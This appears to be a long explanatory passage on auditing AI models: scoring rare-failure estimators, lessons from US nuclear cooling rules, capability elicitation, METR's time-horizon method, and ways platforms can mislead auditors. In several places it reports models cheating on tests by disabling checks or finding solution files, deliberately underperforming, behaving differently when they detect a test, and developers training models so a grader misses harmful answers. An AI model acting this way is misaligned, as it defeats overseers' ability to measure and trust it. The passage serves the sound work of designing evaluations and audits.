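On two other kinds of input, the setting made little difference. An auditor without the true values would have had trouble noticing the problem. The share of accepted steps, a common internal diagnostic, was close to its ideal value even in runs whose final estimates were far too low. Repeating the measurement wouldn't have helped either, because over five runs for each token, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2 percent of the variance in the error, measured in orders of magnitude.

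### Adjusting estimates with the true answers

Wu and Hilton scored the methods with the *Itakura–Saito loss*. If q is the true probability and p is the estimate, the loss is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

The loss is zero for a correct estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton replaced each raw estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c separately for each method and kind of input to minimize the loss.

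After this adjustment, both importance samplers beat QLD on average in every model. In the four-layer model, their losses were 1.92 and 1.48, compared with 2.16 for QLD and 2.62 for the best constant guess.

Parulekar and Liu object that choosing a, b and c requires the true probabilities, which a real audit is supposed to find. The adjustment can also remove the errors that matter. If a method's estimates are always ten times too high, setting a to 0.1 corrects them exactly. If a method returns zero, b turns the zero into a small positive number. Wu and Hilton left out each token when fitting the adjustment used to score it, which prevents overfitting, but they still used the true values of all the other tokens.

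The adjusted scores are useful more narrowly for showing how informative the raw estimates are to someone who can calibrate them. An auditor could try to calibrate a method on failures common enough to sample. But QLD overestimates more as the target becomes rarer, so a correction measured on common failures would probably be too small for rare ones.

### Putting a price on underestimates

Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero, so they could score the raw estimates. They call it the *shifted-power Bregman loss*. In its basic form it is

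q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p

The integral adds up the distance from the truth over the values between q and p. The factor (t + ε)^(−α) gives more weight to values near zero, and more so as α grows. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The factor in front of the integral makes the loss from an error of a given ratio about the same for common and rare events, and an optional extra factor gives more weight to the rarest.

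At α = 1.5, an estimate that is ten times too low costs as much as one that is ten times too high. At α = 2, with ε set to zero, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. Ignoring ε, it gives these values for events as rare as those in the benchmark:

| Error in the estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 | 0.17 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
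| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 | 284 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94 | 328,000 |

The choice of α also affects what an uncertain auditor should report. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, which means 100 failures a day or one. To minimise the expected loss, the auditor should report 10⁻⁷ at α = 1.5, about 5 × 10⁻⁷ at α = 2 and almost 10⁻⁶ at α = 4. The estimate at α = 2 corresponds to 50.5 failures a day, the average of the two possibilities. This is the right estimate for a company whose losses are proportional to the number of failures.

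### How the ranking reverses

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on Wu and Hilton's models, kinds of input and range of probabilities, without the adjustment. They also fixed an error in the public code for QLD, which improved its results. The average losses were:

| Model | α | Better importance sampler | QLD | Multilevel splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
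| 2 layers | 1.5 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, multilevel splitting has the lowest loss, although the two-layer result is nearly a tie. When underestimates are worse, QLD has the lowest loss in every model, because it usually overestimates.

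The importance samplers' losses depend heavily on ε. At α = 2, reporting zero for a true probability of 10⁻⁷ gives a loss of about 300,000 with the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, and a larger ε would reduce that loss. Their ranking of QLD and splitting is more robust, since it stayed the same over a wide range of ε.

The true values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of 48 percent. Splitting's advantage at α = 1.5 came mainly from rare tokens, including those common enough to have fairly reliable true values. For tokens more common than about one in 2 million, QLD did better in the two larger models. QLD was also much faster, taking 1.3 seconds per token in the two-layer model, while splitting took 408.

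QLD tends to overestimate, but the results at α = 2 also show that it doesn't always do so. The largest possible overestimate, a probability of 1, gives a loss of at most 19.7 for a one-in-a-billion event. But QLD's average loss for hexadecimal inputs in the two-layer model was about 14,600, so at least one of its estimates must have been more than 14,000 times too low.

The same calculation shows a weakness in strongly asymmetric scoring. A method that reported a probability of 1 for every token would score below 20 at α = 2 and beat QLD in the two larger models, although it would give the auditor no information. For audits of catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6. At α = 4, reporting a probability of 1 for a one-in-a-billion event incurs no greater loss than an estimate that is a third too low. An auditor who uses such a score should therefore also require the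 method to distinguish common failures from rare ones, for instance by reporting its loss at α = 1.5 too.

The auditor should choose α before seeing the estimates, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can decide which method comes out best. The choice should depend on how much harm a missed failure and a false alarm would each do, which will differ between, say, a chatbot that recommends films and one that answers questions about drug doses.

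All these experiments used tiny models, random strings of tokens and failures that consist of a single token, which a developer could block. The failures that worry people usually take many tokens and occur in response to natural text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence that auditors should combine with other tests, not as a safety guarantee.

### Conservative and realistic rules for nuclear reactors

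Nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar choice since the 1970s. If a large pipe breaks in a reactor, coolant escapes, and an emergency system has to cool the fuel so that it doesn't overheat. Such accidents are too rare for anyone to measure the system's performance from experience, so engineers calculate it. The US federal regulation *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* limits the calculated temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel to 2,200 °F.

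The older way to do the calculation follows the eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, which prescribes pessimistic inputs. Engineers normally have to assume that the reactor was running at 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for instrument error, and that radioactive decay gives off 1.2 times the heat stated in a 1971 draft standard. Together, these two assumptions raise the decay heat by about 22 percent. Engineers must also assume that the most damaging single failure of the emergency equipment has occurred.

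The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added an alternative in a final rule (Federal Register, 1988). A company may use a realistic model if it compares the model with experiments, estimates the uncertainty of the result, and shows a high probability that the reactor stays within the limits. The NRC considered the 95th percentile high enough. If a realistic model gave 1,700 °F with a standard uncertainty of 150 °F and errors that follow a bell curve, the 95th percentile would be about 1,950 °F, which is within the limit. This approach resembles JCGM's advice to work out a realistic uncertainty before adding any safety factor.

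The case for requiring pessimistic inputs is strongest when people understand the system poorly. Companies don't have to quantify an uncertainty that nobody knows how to quantify, and an outsider can easily check whether they used the required inputs. The NRC said that Appendix K's large margins had served the public well in 1974, when the emergency systems were highly uncertain. It let companies keep using Appendix K indefinitely because it judged that both methods gave adequate protection, and that large breaks were so unlikely that the choice hardly affected the risk to the public.

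The main disadvantage of a pessimistic calculation is that it doesn't describe what would actually happen. *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance*, a 1977 paper on work at the reactor manufacturer Combustion Engineering, made this point about Appendix K and added that nobody had quantified how conservative the company's licensing model was. The paper therefore relaxed selected assumptions to get a more realistic result. By 1988, research had shown that real temperatures would be much lower than the calculated ones. The NRC argued that the old method could lead to worse designs and operating procedures and that it restricted some reactors unnecessarily.

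One commenter on the rule replied that there was nothing wrong with large margins and that the NRC only wanted to save money. The NRC answered that safety factors should shrink as uncertainty does, because money spent on unnecessary margins could improve safety elsewhere. That argument depends on what companies do with the savings. Companies could use some of the margin to run reactors at higher power, although the NRC's staff judged that a 5 percent increase would add negligible risk.

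A realistic model is also harder to review. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, by Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, describes the method developed to evaluate a model's uncertainty. When the NRC adopted the rule, it acknowledged that its own uncertainty method had not yet been fully demonstrated, and that some reviewers doubted a full demonstration would succeed. It also accepted that nobody could calculate the required probability with full mathematical rigour. Its later guide to realistic calculations lists acceptable models and data, but companies must still justify using them for each plant, which is another case of the transfer problem.

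The two approaches can be mixed. The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) lets companies use a smaller margin on reactor power than the fixed 2 percent if they show that the smaller margin covers their instruments' error.

### When pessimistic inputs give an optimistic result

A conservative input doesn't always produce a conservative output. Under Appendix K, engineers must assume that the coolant pumps are locked if this gives the highest cladding temperature, and that they spin freely otherwise. They must also try at least three values for a coefficient that affects how fast coolant escapes, and extend the range downward if a lower value would give the highest temperature. In both cases, they have to do the calculation to find out which assumption is pessimistic.

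The same problem can arise in an AI audit. Suppose a model fails 50 times a day without a safeguard and 10 times with it, so the safeguard prevents 40 failures a day. An estimator that triples every failure rate gives 150 and 30. Both figures are pessimistic, but the auditor would conclude that the safeguard prevents 120 failures a day instead of 40.

Appendix K also mistakenly listed a formula by Dougall and Rohsenow as acceptable for calculating how quickly heat passes from the cladding to the coolant. Later research showed that the formula sometimes overstates this rate, which makes the calculated temperature too low. In 1988 the NRC removed the formula from the list but let companies keep it in models already approved, because other assumptions made those models conservative overall. If changes to a company's model lower the calculated temperature by 50 °F or more, the company can no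 longer use the formula under conditions where it overstates the rate.

The NRC knew that the models were conservative overall because it had compared them with its own realistic calculations. Without a realistic model, it could not have known whether the other margins were large enough to offset the faulty formula.

Companies must also report errors in both directions. A company has 30 days to report errors and changes whose absolute effects add up to more than 50 °F. One error that raises the calculated temperature by 40 °F and another that lowers it by 40 °F count as 80 °F, not zero. This rule would bring both bugs in the earlier example to the regulator's attention, even though they canceled out and the final result was correct.

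Both options remained in the regulations in the summer of 2026. The NRC has since proposed broad changes to reactor licensing, according to Patel (2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*) and gHale (2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

An AI regulator could not yet prescribe QLD the way the NRC prescribes Appendix K. QLD sometimes gives estimates that are far too low, and nobody has an accurate method for large models that could be used to check its overall margin. Multilevel splitting doesn't meet the standard for realistic models either, because the uncertainty reported with its estimates, if any, doesn't cover errors in the fitted distribution.

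Random sampling provides a conservative limit. If an auditor tests n randomly chosen queries and finds no failures, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For a model that receives 100 million queries a day, an auditor who finds no failures in a million tests should therefore report "at most 300 failures a day" instead of zero. To lower the limit to ten a day, they would need 30 million tests without a failure. They also have to draw the tests from the kind of queries that users will send, and raise the limit to allow for failures that the grader misses.

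## Capability tests as lower bounds

A random sample of ordinary queries can show how often a model fails in normal use, but not what a determined person could get it to do, because that person won't send ordinary queries. To measure what such a person could get from the model, evaluators adjust the prompts, tools and number of attempts until it performs as well as they can make it, a process they call *elicitation*.

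The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques for eliciting a model's capabilities. Evaluators can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, or have it write many answers and pick the best. They can also put it in a *scaffold*, software that runs it through repeated rounds of work, or have several copies criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power.

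Elicitation is a form of tuning, since the evaluator looks at the results and keeps the highest-scoring settings. But this selection rule doesn't depend on what the evaluator expects, and stopping too early can only make the model look weaker than it is. A model that breaks into a test network with one prompt out of fifty can break into that network, despite the 49 failures. The result is a lower bound on the model's ability, as long as the successes are real.

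### What makes a success real

A model that saw a task's solution during training may solve it from memory, so evaluators try to keep their tasks private. Models also cheat. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives examples such as searching for answers online, disabling the checks a program has to pass, and finding solution files left in the test environment. It advises evaluators to cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolate the test environment, and scan transcripts for cheating.

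A model can also succeed by luck. If it guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options, it has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Breaking into a network by luck is far less likely, so a single success there is much stronger evidence of capability.

Evaluators who try several set-ups and report the success rate of the best one also have to account for that selection. The best of 20 set-ups, like the best of 20 judge prompts, probably scored highest partly by luck, so its score is no longer a lower bound.

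To get a valid bound, the evaluators run the chosen set-up on new tasks. If the model solves 18 of 40, they can say with 95 percent confidence that it solves at least about 32 percent of tasks like these. With a better set-up, it might solve many more.

### Keeping the tuning away from the test

The AI Security Institute's protocol is a checklist that guards against both too little elicitation and overfitting to the test. To elicit enough, researchers look for glaring failures and fix them, check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. To avoid overfitting, they choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep information about the test tasks from leaking into the tuning. They also report techniques that didn't work, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat them, but this also lets readers see how many attempts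 preceded a success.

The Network refers to this protocol when it recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour by hand on two to five tasks, tune their settings on 70 to 80 percent, and use the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final result. The Network describes tuning and reporting on the same tasks as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

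The split makes the result less precise. With 100 tasks, about 25 are left for the final test, so a measured success rate of 50 percent has a standard error of 10 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, since an evaluator with thousands of tasks doesn't need to use most of them for tuning.

Guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also require a summary of each run that counts as failed, explaining what happened and why. A failure can count if it never appeared on the development tasks, if the evaluators tried to fix it there without success, if their fix didn't carry over to the test, or if it remained after they had dealt with the five biggest sources of failure on the development tasks.

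None of this measures how much ability the evaluators missed. The AI Security Institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. An evaluator therefore can't correct this year's score by adding the improvement a technique gave on last year's model.

### From a lower bound to a claim of safety

A developer who wants to show that a model is safe to release might argue as follows:

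1. The model is safe if nobody can get more than a certain level of dangerous ability out of it. Call this level L.
2. In tests, the evaluators' best set-up reached a level T, which is below L.
3. Therefore the model is safe.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The model's full ability is T plus whatever the evaluators failed to bring out, and the argument works only if that gap is smaller than L − T. The tests don't measure the gap, so the developer knows that T can only be too low but can't put a limit on how far. An action log that stops counting at 100 has the same problem, since the true count could be any number from 100 up.

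A capability test can greatly underestimate what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of security flaws. The model at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, which are flaws that let an attacker write beyond the memory set aside for some data. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, it exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and 100 percent in several attempts. If a regulator had set the limit at 50 percent, the original result would have seemed to leave a tenfold margin.

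Barnett and Thiergart argue that more thorough testing can't solve this problem, because evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have found the best set-up. Further training or new tools might let a model do what it previously couldn't. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might also learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse, where evaluators only need to find more of what the model can do than attackers could. This is possible in principle if evaluators have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to train it further. It also requires keeping the model's weights from being stolen, and they think current evaluations very probably miss important threats. If the danger is that the model itself acts harmfully, outperforming human attackers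 is not enough, because the model may use its abilities better than any evaluator can. It may also deliberately underperform in a test.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed attempt at elicitation is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks an ability. The strength of the evidence depends on how often elicitation succeeds when the ability is there. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability, and the elicitation procedure finds the ability in 90 percent of the models that have it. If the procedure finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 50 to 9 percent. If the procedure finds the ability in only 20 percent of the models that have it, the chance falls to 44 percent. To interpret a failed attempt, the auditor therefore needs some way to measure that success rate.

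### When elicitation does limit the risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when elicitation can provide an upper bound. For misuse, this mostly depends on whether the evaluators have more labour and skill than the attackers they stand in for. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists acting alone.

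Such a bound becomes outdated as scaffolds and training methods improve. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests with the new methods and respond to the results. If the developer has published the weights, the evaluators would have to anticipate everything the research community might discover.

To limit what a model might do by itself, evaluators can train it on a dangerous task and then test it on similar ones. For the result to be an upper bound, whatever holds the model back in the test must also hold it back during training, the training must penalise it, and the training must then remove it. Redwood describes how each of these conditions can fail:

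- If evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training, one of the other five may involve an obstacle that never came up in training.
- Human demonstrations can teach a model methods that suit it badly. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as people do.
- Demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them to change the model's behaviour. Training may also be unable to bring out abilities that a model acquires only over weeks of work.

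Evaluators can't solve this by making the training tasks almost identical to the test tasks, because the model might then learn a skill it didn't have before, and the test would overstate its original ability.

Redwood considers the effectiveness of elicitation an empirical question. It endorses testing this by taking a model whose full ability is known, making it underperform, and checking whether elicitation recovers that ability. This is calibration on reference cases, and it could supply the success rate in the calculation above. But the result may not transfer, because a model deliberately made to underperform may respond differently from one that underperforms for other reasons. Researchers also can't construct such a test for an ability that nobody has yet elicited.

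### METR's time horizon

Even when every success is real, a figure that summarises many results can be too high. METR summarises a model's performance as a *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. Software and people flag runs that may involve cheating, and several reviewers check the flagged runs. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure how long most of the tasks take people, METR paid skilled professionals to do them and took the geometric mean of the successful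 times for each task. For the other tasks, it relied mainly on experts' estimates.

METR then fits a curve for each model. For a task of length t, the curve gives

odds of success = (h/t)^β

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When t equals h the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of h and β that make the model's results most probable, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

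The same curve gives an 80% horizon. A chance of 80 percent means odds of 4, so

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours if β is 1 but only about 70 minutes if β is 0.6.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can have very different success rates on different two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

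### The regularisation mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software chose h and β by maximising 10 times the log-likelihood, which measures how well the curve fits, minus β². This penalty, a form of regularisation, made every curve slightly too flat.

Suppose a strong model solves 80 percent of two-hour tasks, and most of the evidence about it comes from those tasks. If β is 1, the curve reaches 50 percent at 8 hours. If the penalty flattens the curve by lowering β to 0.9, and the curve still passes through 80 percent at two hours, it reaches 50 percent at 9.3 hours, which is 17 percent too high. For a weak model that solves 20 percent of the two-hour tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 30 minutes to 26.

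This matches what METR found when it removed the penalty. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of weak models tended to rise. The penalty had therefore slightly exaggerated the growth in horizons over time. It had also generally made 80% horizons too low.

METR could have predicted this bias, because penalising steep slopes makes the fitted slopes too shallow. To measure the error, METR could have invented a model with a 12-hour horizon, simulated its successes and failures on the real list of tasks, and checked whether the software returned 12 hours. Such reference cases take almost no effort to create, and their true values are known exactly.

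The mistake was discovered only later, but METR had published the method with its code and data. Anyone could find the penalty in the code, refit the curves without it and see how much each result changed. METR also lists the dated correction in a public log of updates.

### Other defensible choices

The penalty was an error, but METR also tested choices on which competent analysts could disagree. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, an outside reanalysis, looked more closely at the human times. The last two rows of this table come from that work and the others from METR's:

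| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for other models |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correction for noise in the task lengths | Roughly 25–40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Failed human attempts included | 28–47% higher |
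| Human times wrong in one direction by the typical difference between people | Higher or lower by a factor of 2.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon in March 2026, about 12 hours. When METR changed all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the record had improved. A steep curve gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability, so a few such failures flatten the fitted curve and move the point of 50 percent success to longer tasks. The horizon is therefore not a lower bound on what the model can do, although each real success still is.

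The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from leaving out the public RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that developers could exploit this. Some ranges of task length contain only a handful of tasks, and METR has published their topics, so training a model on cybersecurity contests could raise its horizon. The model would really solve those tasks, but the horizon would overstate its ability on other tasks of the same length.

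The effect of noise in the task lengths is the most uncertain. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the experts' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than they seem, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 38 minutes, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 percent.

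METR also tested each type of curve by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and comparing its predictions for the omitted tasks with the actual results. A curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. An analyst could use this test to choose a curve without knowing which horizon it would produce.

### Running out of hard tasks

These choices became more important as the models improved. In the two-hour example, the slope matters because the evidence is at 2 hours and the horizon is at 8. If the test also included many tasks between 8 and 30 hours long, and the model failed a good share of them, those results would largely determine where the curve crosses 50 percent. Without them, the horizon is an extrapolation, and a small change in the slope changes it greatly.

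In January, METR (2026) expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The latest models could already do most of them, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded test as nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

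METR published a larger update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task required models to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Tasks like this are harder to saturate, but they depend on human judgement, so graders' errors affect the measurement.

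### Levels and trends

A METR note on the method's limits, written by one of the original study's main authors, puts more weight on the trend than on any one model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was estimated at 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the note says the true horizon could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours. It also warns that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually. Almost all the tasks are self-contained, unlike most jobs, and measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths.

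The trend is more reliable because many errors cancel. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles, but the time it takes for horizons to double stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that this doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

Extrapolations of the trend, however, depend on the assumed growth curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another outside reanalysis, fitted four curves that described the past about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the horizon would reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033. With one form of accelerating growth, it would reach that length between mid-2028 and early 2032.

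In that reanalysis, the analyst also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because METR ignored differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. METR's staff replied that the fitted slope already reflects those differences, and the analyst conceded misdescribing METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

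Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the time horizon as a unit of measurement. Using results from 26 AI models, Fithian let task difficulty vary freely with the time humans need and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Curves fitted this way also predicted unseen results better than less flexible curves.

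The doubling time could still be biased if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled. METR would then have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular, and the error wouldn't cancel. METR's public data include only the average human time for each task, so ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

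## What an outside auditor can check

METR publishes its code and much of its data, so outsiders could refit its curves and dispute its choices. Few audits are this open. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers who share confidential information with outside assessors usually do so under individual contracts that the public can't see. The developers can also influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Readers of the audit can't repeat the measurement, so they have to judge the result by the procedure behind it.

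The argument for preferring known-bias estimators in this situation has four premises:

1. The reader can't see the true value.
2. The people who choose the settings may have an interest in the result.
3. An error stated beforehand limits how far their choices can move the result.
4. The stated error holds for the audited model.

If all of these are true, the reader can work out how wrong the result might be without trusting whoever produced it, which isn't possible with a tuned estimate.

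### Hidden values and interested parties

An auditor can usually learn something about the true value, for example by paying people to label a random sample of answers or by directly verifying that a break-in succeeded. If a few hundred labels would settle the question, the auditor doesn't need to decide which estimator to trust. That choice matters most for properties that labelling can't reveal, such as a language model's local learning coefficient (LLC), and for failures too rare to sample.

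The interests of the people involved are easier to show. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard terms that stop companies from choosing auditors likely to favour them. An auditor may also want a reassuring result to help win another contract, or an alarming one to attract attention.

Sensible advice can also let a developer's interest influence a result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This can catch a faulty copy of the model, such as one a cloud provider has compressed too much. But the developer's score then becomes the expected value, and the evaluator can make the same mistake as the analyst with two bugs. To avoid this, the evaluator has to inspect runs that agree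 with the score just as carefully, which takes more time.

### How much a stated error limits

Suppose the true value is 20, and a developer can choose among ten procedures whose errors can't exceed 3 units in either direction. Whichever it picks, the result will lie between 17 and 23, so the range from 3 units below the result to 3 units above it will always contain the true value. In the earlier example of ten settings with no stated error, the developer could have reported a result as low as 11 or as high as 29.

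Most stated errors hold only with some probability, however. If a developer has 20 procedures, each with a valid 95 percent interval, and their errors are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one interval misses the true value. A developer who runs all 20 and reports only one therefore regains some of the freedom to choose the result, which the stated errors were supposed to remove. The reader needs to know either that the procedure was chosen in advance or how many procedures the developer tried.

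Stating an estimator's error limits only the choices made in measuring the model. The developer also controls the model itself, and can change it after the audit, make it answer the auditor differently from other users, or train it to do well on the test.

### Switching models after the audit

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens if a platform switches models after an audit. In their set-up, an auditor sends the platform some cases and records its yes-or-no decisions. The platform may then replace its model, but the new one must give the same answers to the audited cases, because the auditor could send those again. The auditor wants to know how much the difference in approval rates between two groups could change undetected.

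For example, suppose a lender has 10,000 possible applicants, 5,000 from each of two groups. The auditor tests 500 from each group and finds that the lender approves half of each. After the audit, the lender switches to a model that gives the same answers for the tested applicants but approves all 4,500 untested applicants in one group and none in the other. The approval rates are now 95 and 5 percent.

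If the lender's models can produce any pattern of decisions, the auditor learns nothing about other applicants from testing one, so a cleverer choice of applicants wouldn't help. The possible gap equals the untested share of each group, whichever applicants the auditor picks. To keep the gap below 10 points, the auditor would have to test more than 90 percent of each group. Godinot and colleagues proved the general result that if a platform's models can fit any data, no audit strategy beats random sampling, even one that uses earlier answers to choose the next question.

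An auditor can do better if they know that the platform uses simple models. With random sampling, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to

log|H| / ε²

where |H| is the number of different models the platform might use and ε is the largest undetected change that the auditor will accept. If the lender had only 1,000 possible models, the logarithm would be about 7. If any pattern of decisions on 10,000 applicants is possible, there are 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ models and the logarithm is about 6,900, so the formula asks for more questions than there are applicants. In experiments with common types of model for tabular data, Godinot and colleagues found that those able to fit more patterns were harder to audit robustly.

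This result partly favours known-bias estimators. Random sampling is simple, statisticians know its error, and in this setting an auditor loses nothing by using it. Sampling 500 applicants from each group also gives the auditor a fairly accurate estimate of the approval rates of the model that answered. But the stated error doesn't apply to a different model that the lender uses the following week. The theorem concerns yes-or-no decisions and differences between groups, so it doesn't directly cover an audit of, say, how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Godinot and colleagues hope their work will persuade regulators that auditors need more than the ability to send questions and read answers.

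### Giving the auditor different answers

A platform that can recognise an auditor's questions can mislead the auditor without switching models. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, studied a platform that gives the auditor fair-looking answers while treating its users differently. They point out that auditors usually have to notify platforms before an audit, which makes this deception easier.

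The auditor's defence is to know roughly what honest answers look like. A model that approves applicants at random would treat both groups equally, but no lender would use it, so the auditor can check whether the answers are plausible for a working model as well as fair. This fails if the platform knows what the auditor considers plausible, because it can then answer as a plausible and fair model would. Some plausible models must be fair, since otherwise the auditor could have concluded that the platform was unfair without testing it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues conclude that auditors have to keep what they consider plausible private, and shouldn't rely on public datasets to determine it.

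One proposed check uses a private set of cases for which the auditor already knows the right decisions. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 such cases, 500 from each group, and the lender's real model approves 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. To hide the 20-point gap, the lender has to change at least 100 answers. If its real model disagrees with the auditor's labels on 15 percent of cases, and all the changed answers were correct before, the disagreement rises to at least 25 percent. An auditor who becomes suspicious at 20 percent would catch the lender.

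A lender with a gap of 8 points would have to change only 40 answers. This would raise its disagreement to 19 percent, and it would pass. The private labels therefore only limit how large a gap a lender can hide. A lower threshold would catch smaller gaps, but the auditor would also accuse a larger number of honest lenders whose models are inaccurate. A lender can hide a larger gap if some of the answers it changes were wrong to begin with, because correcting them reduces the disagreement.

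A language model can mislead an auditor without anyone at the company arranging it. The Network warns that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and that it may have detected the test even if it never mentions one.

### Training to a published test

Publishing a procedure helps outsiders check it, but it also lets developers optimise against it. The grader described earlier catches three quarters of harmful answers, so the auditor divides its measured rate of 3 percent by 0.75 to get the true rate of 4 percent. If the developer then trains the model against this grader, the model might still give harmful answers 4 percent of the time but word them differently, so that the grader catches only a quarter of them. The measured rate would fall to 1 percent, and the published correction would give 1.3 percent.

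The correction was right for the models on which the auditor measured it, but it became wrong because the developer knew about it. Making a procedure the official test can therefore make its bias unknown. A developer can also cause this problem by accident, by using the grader to choose between versions of the model.

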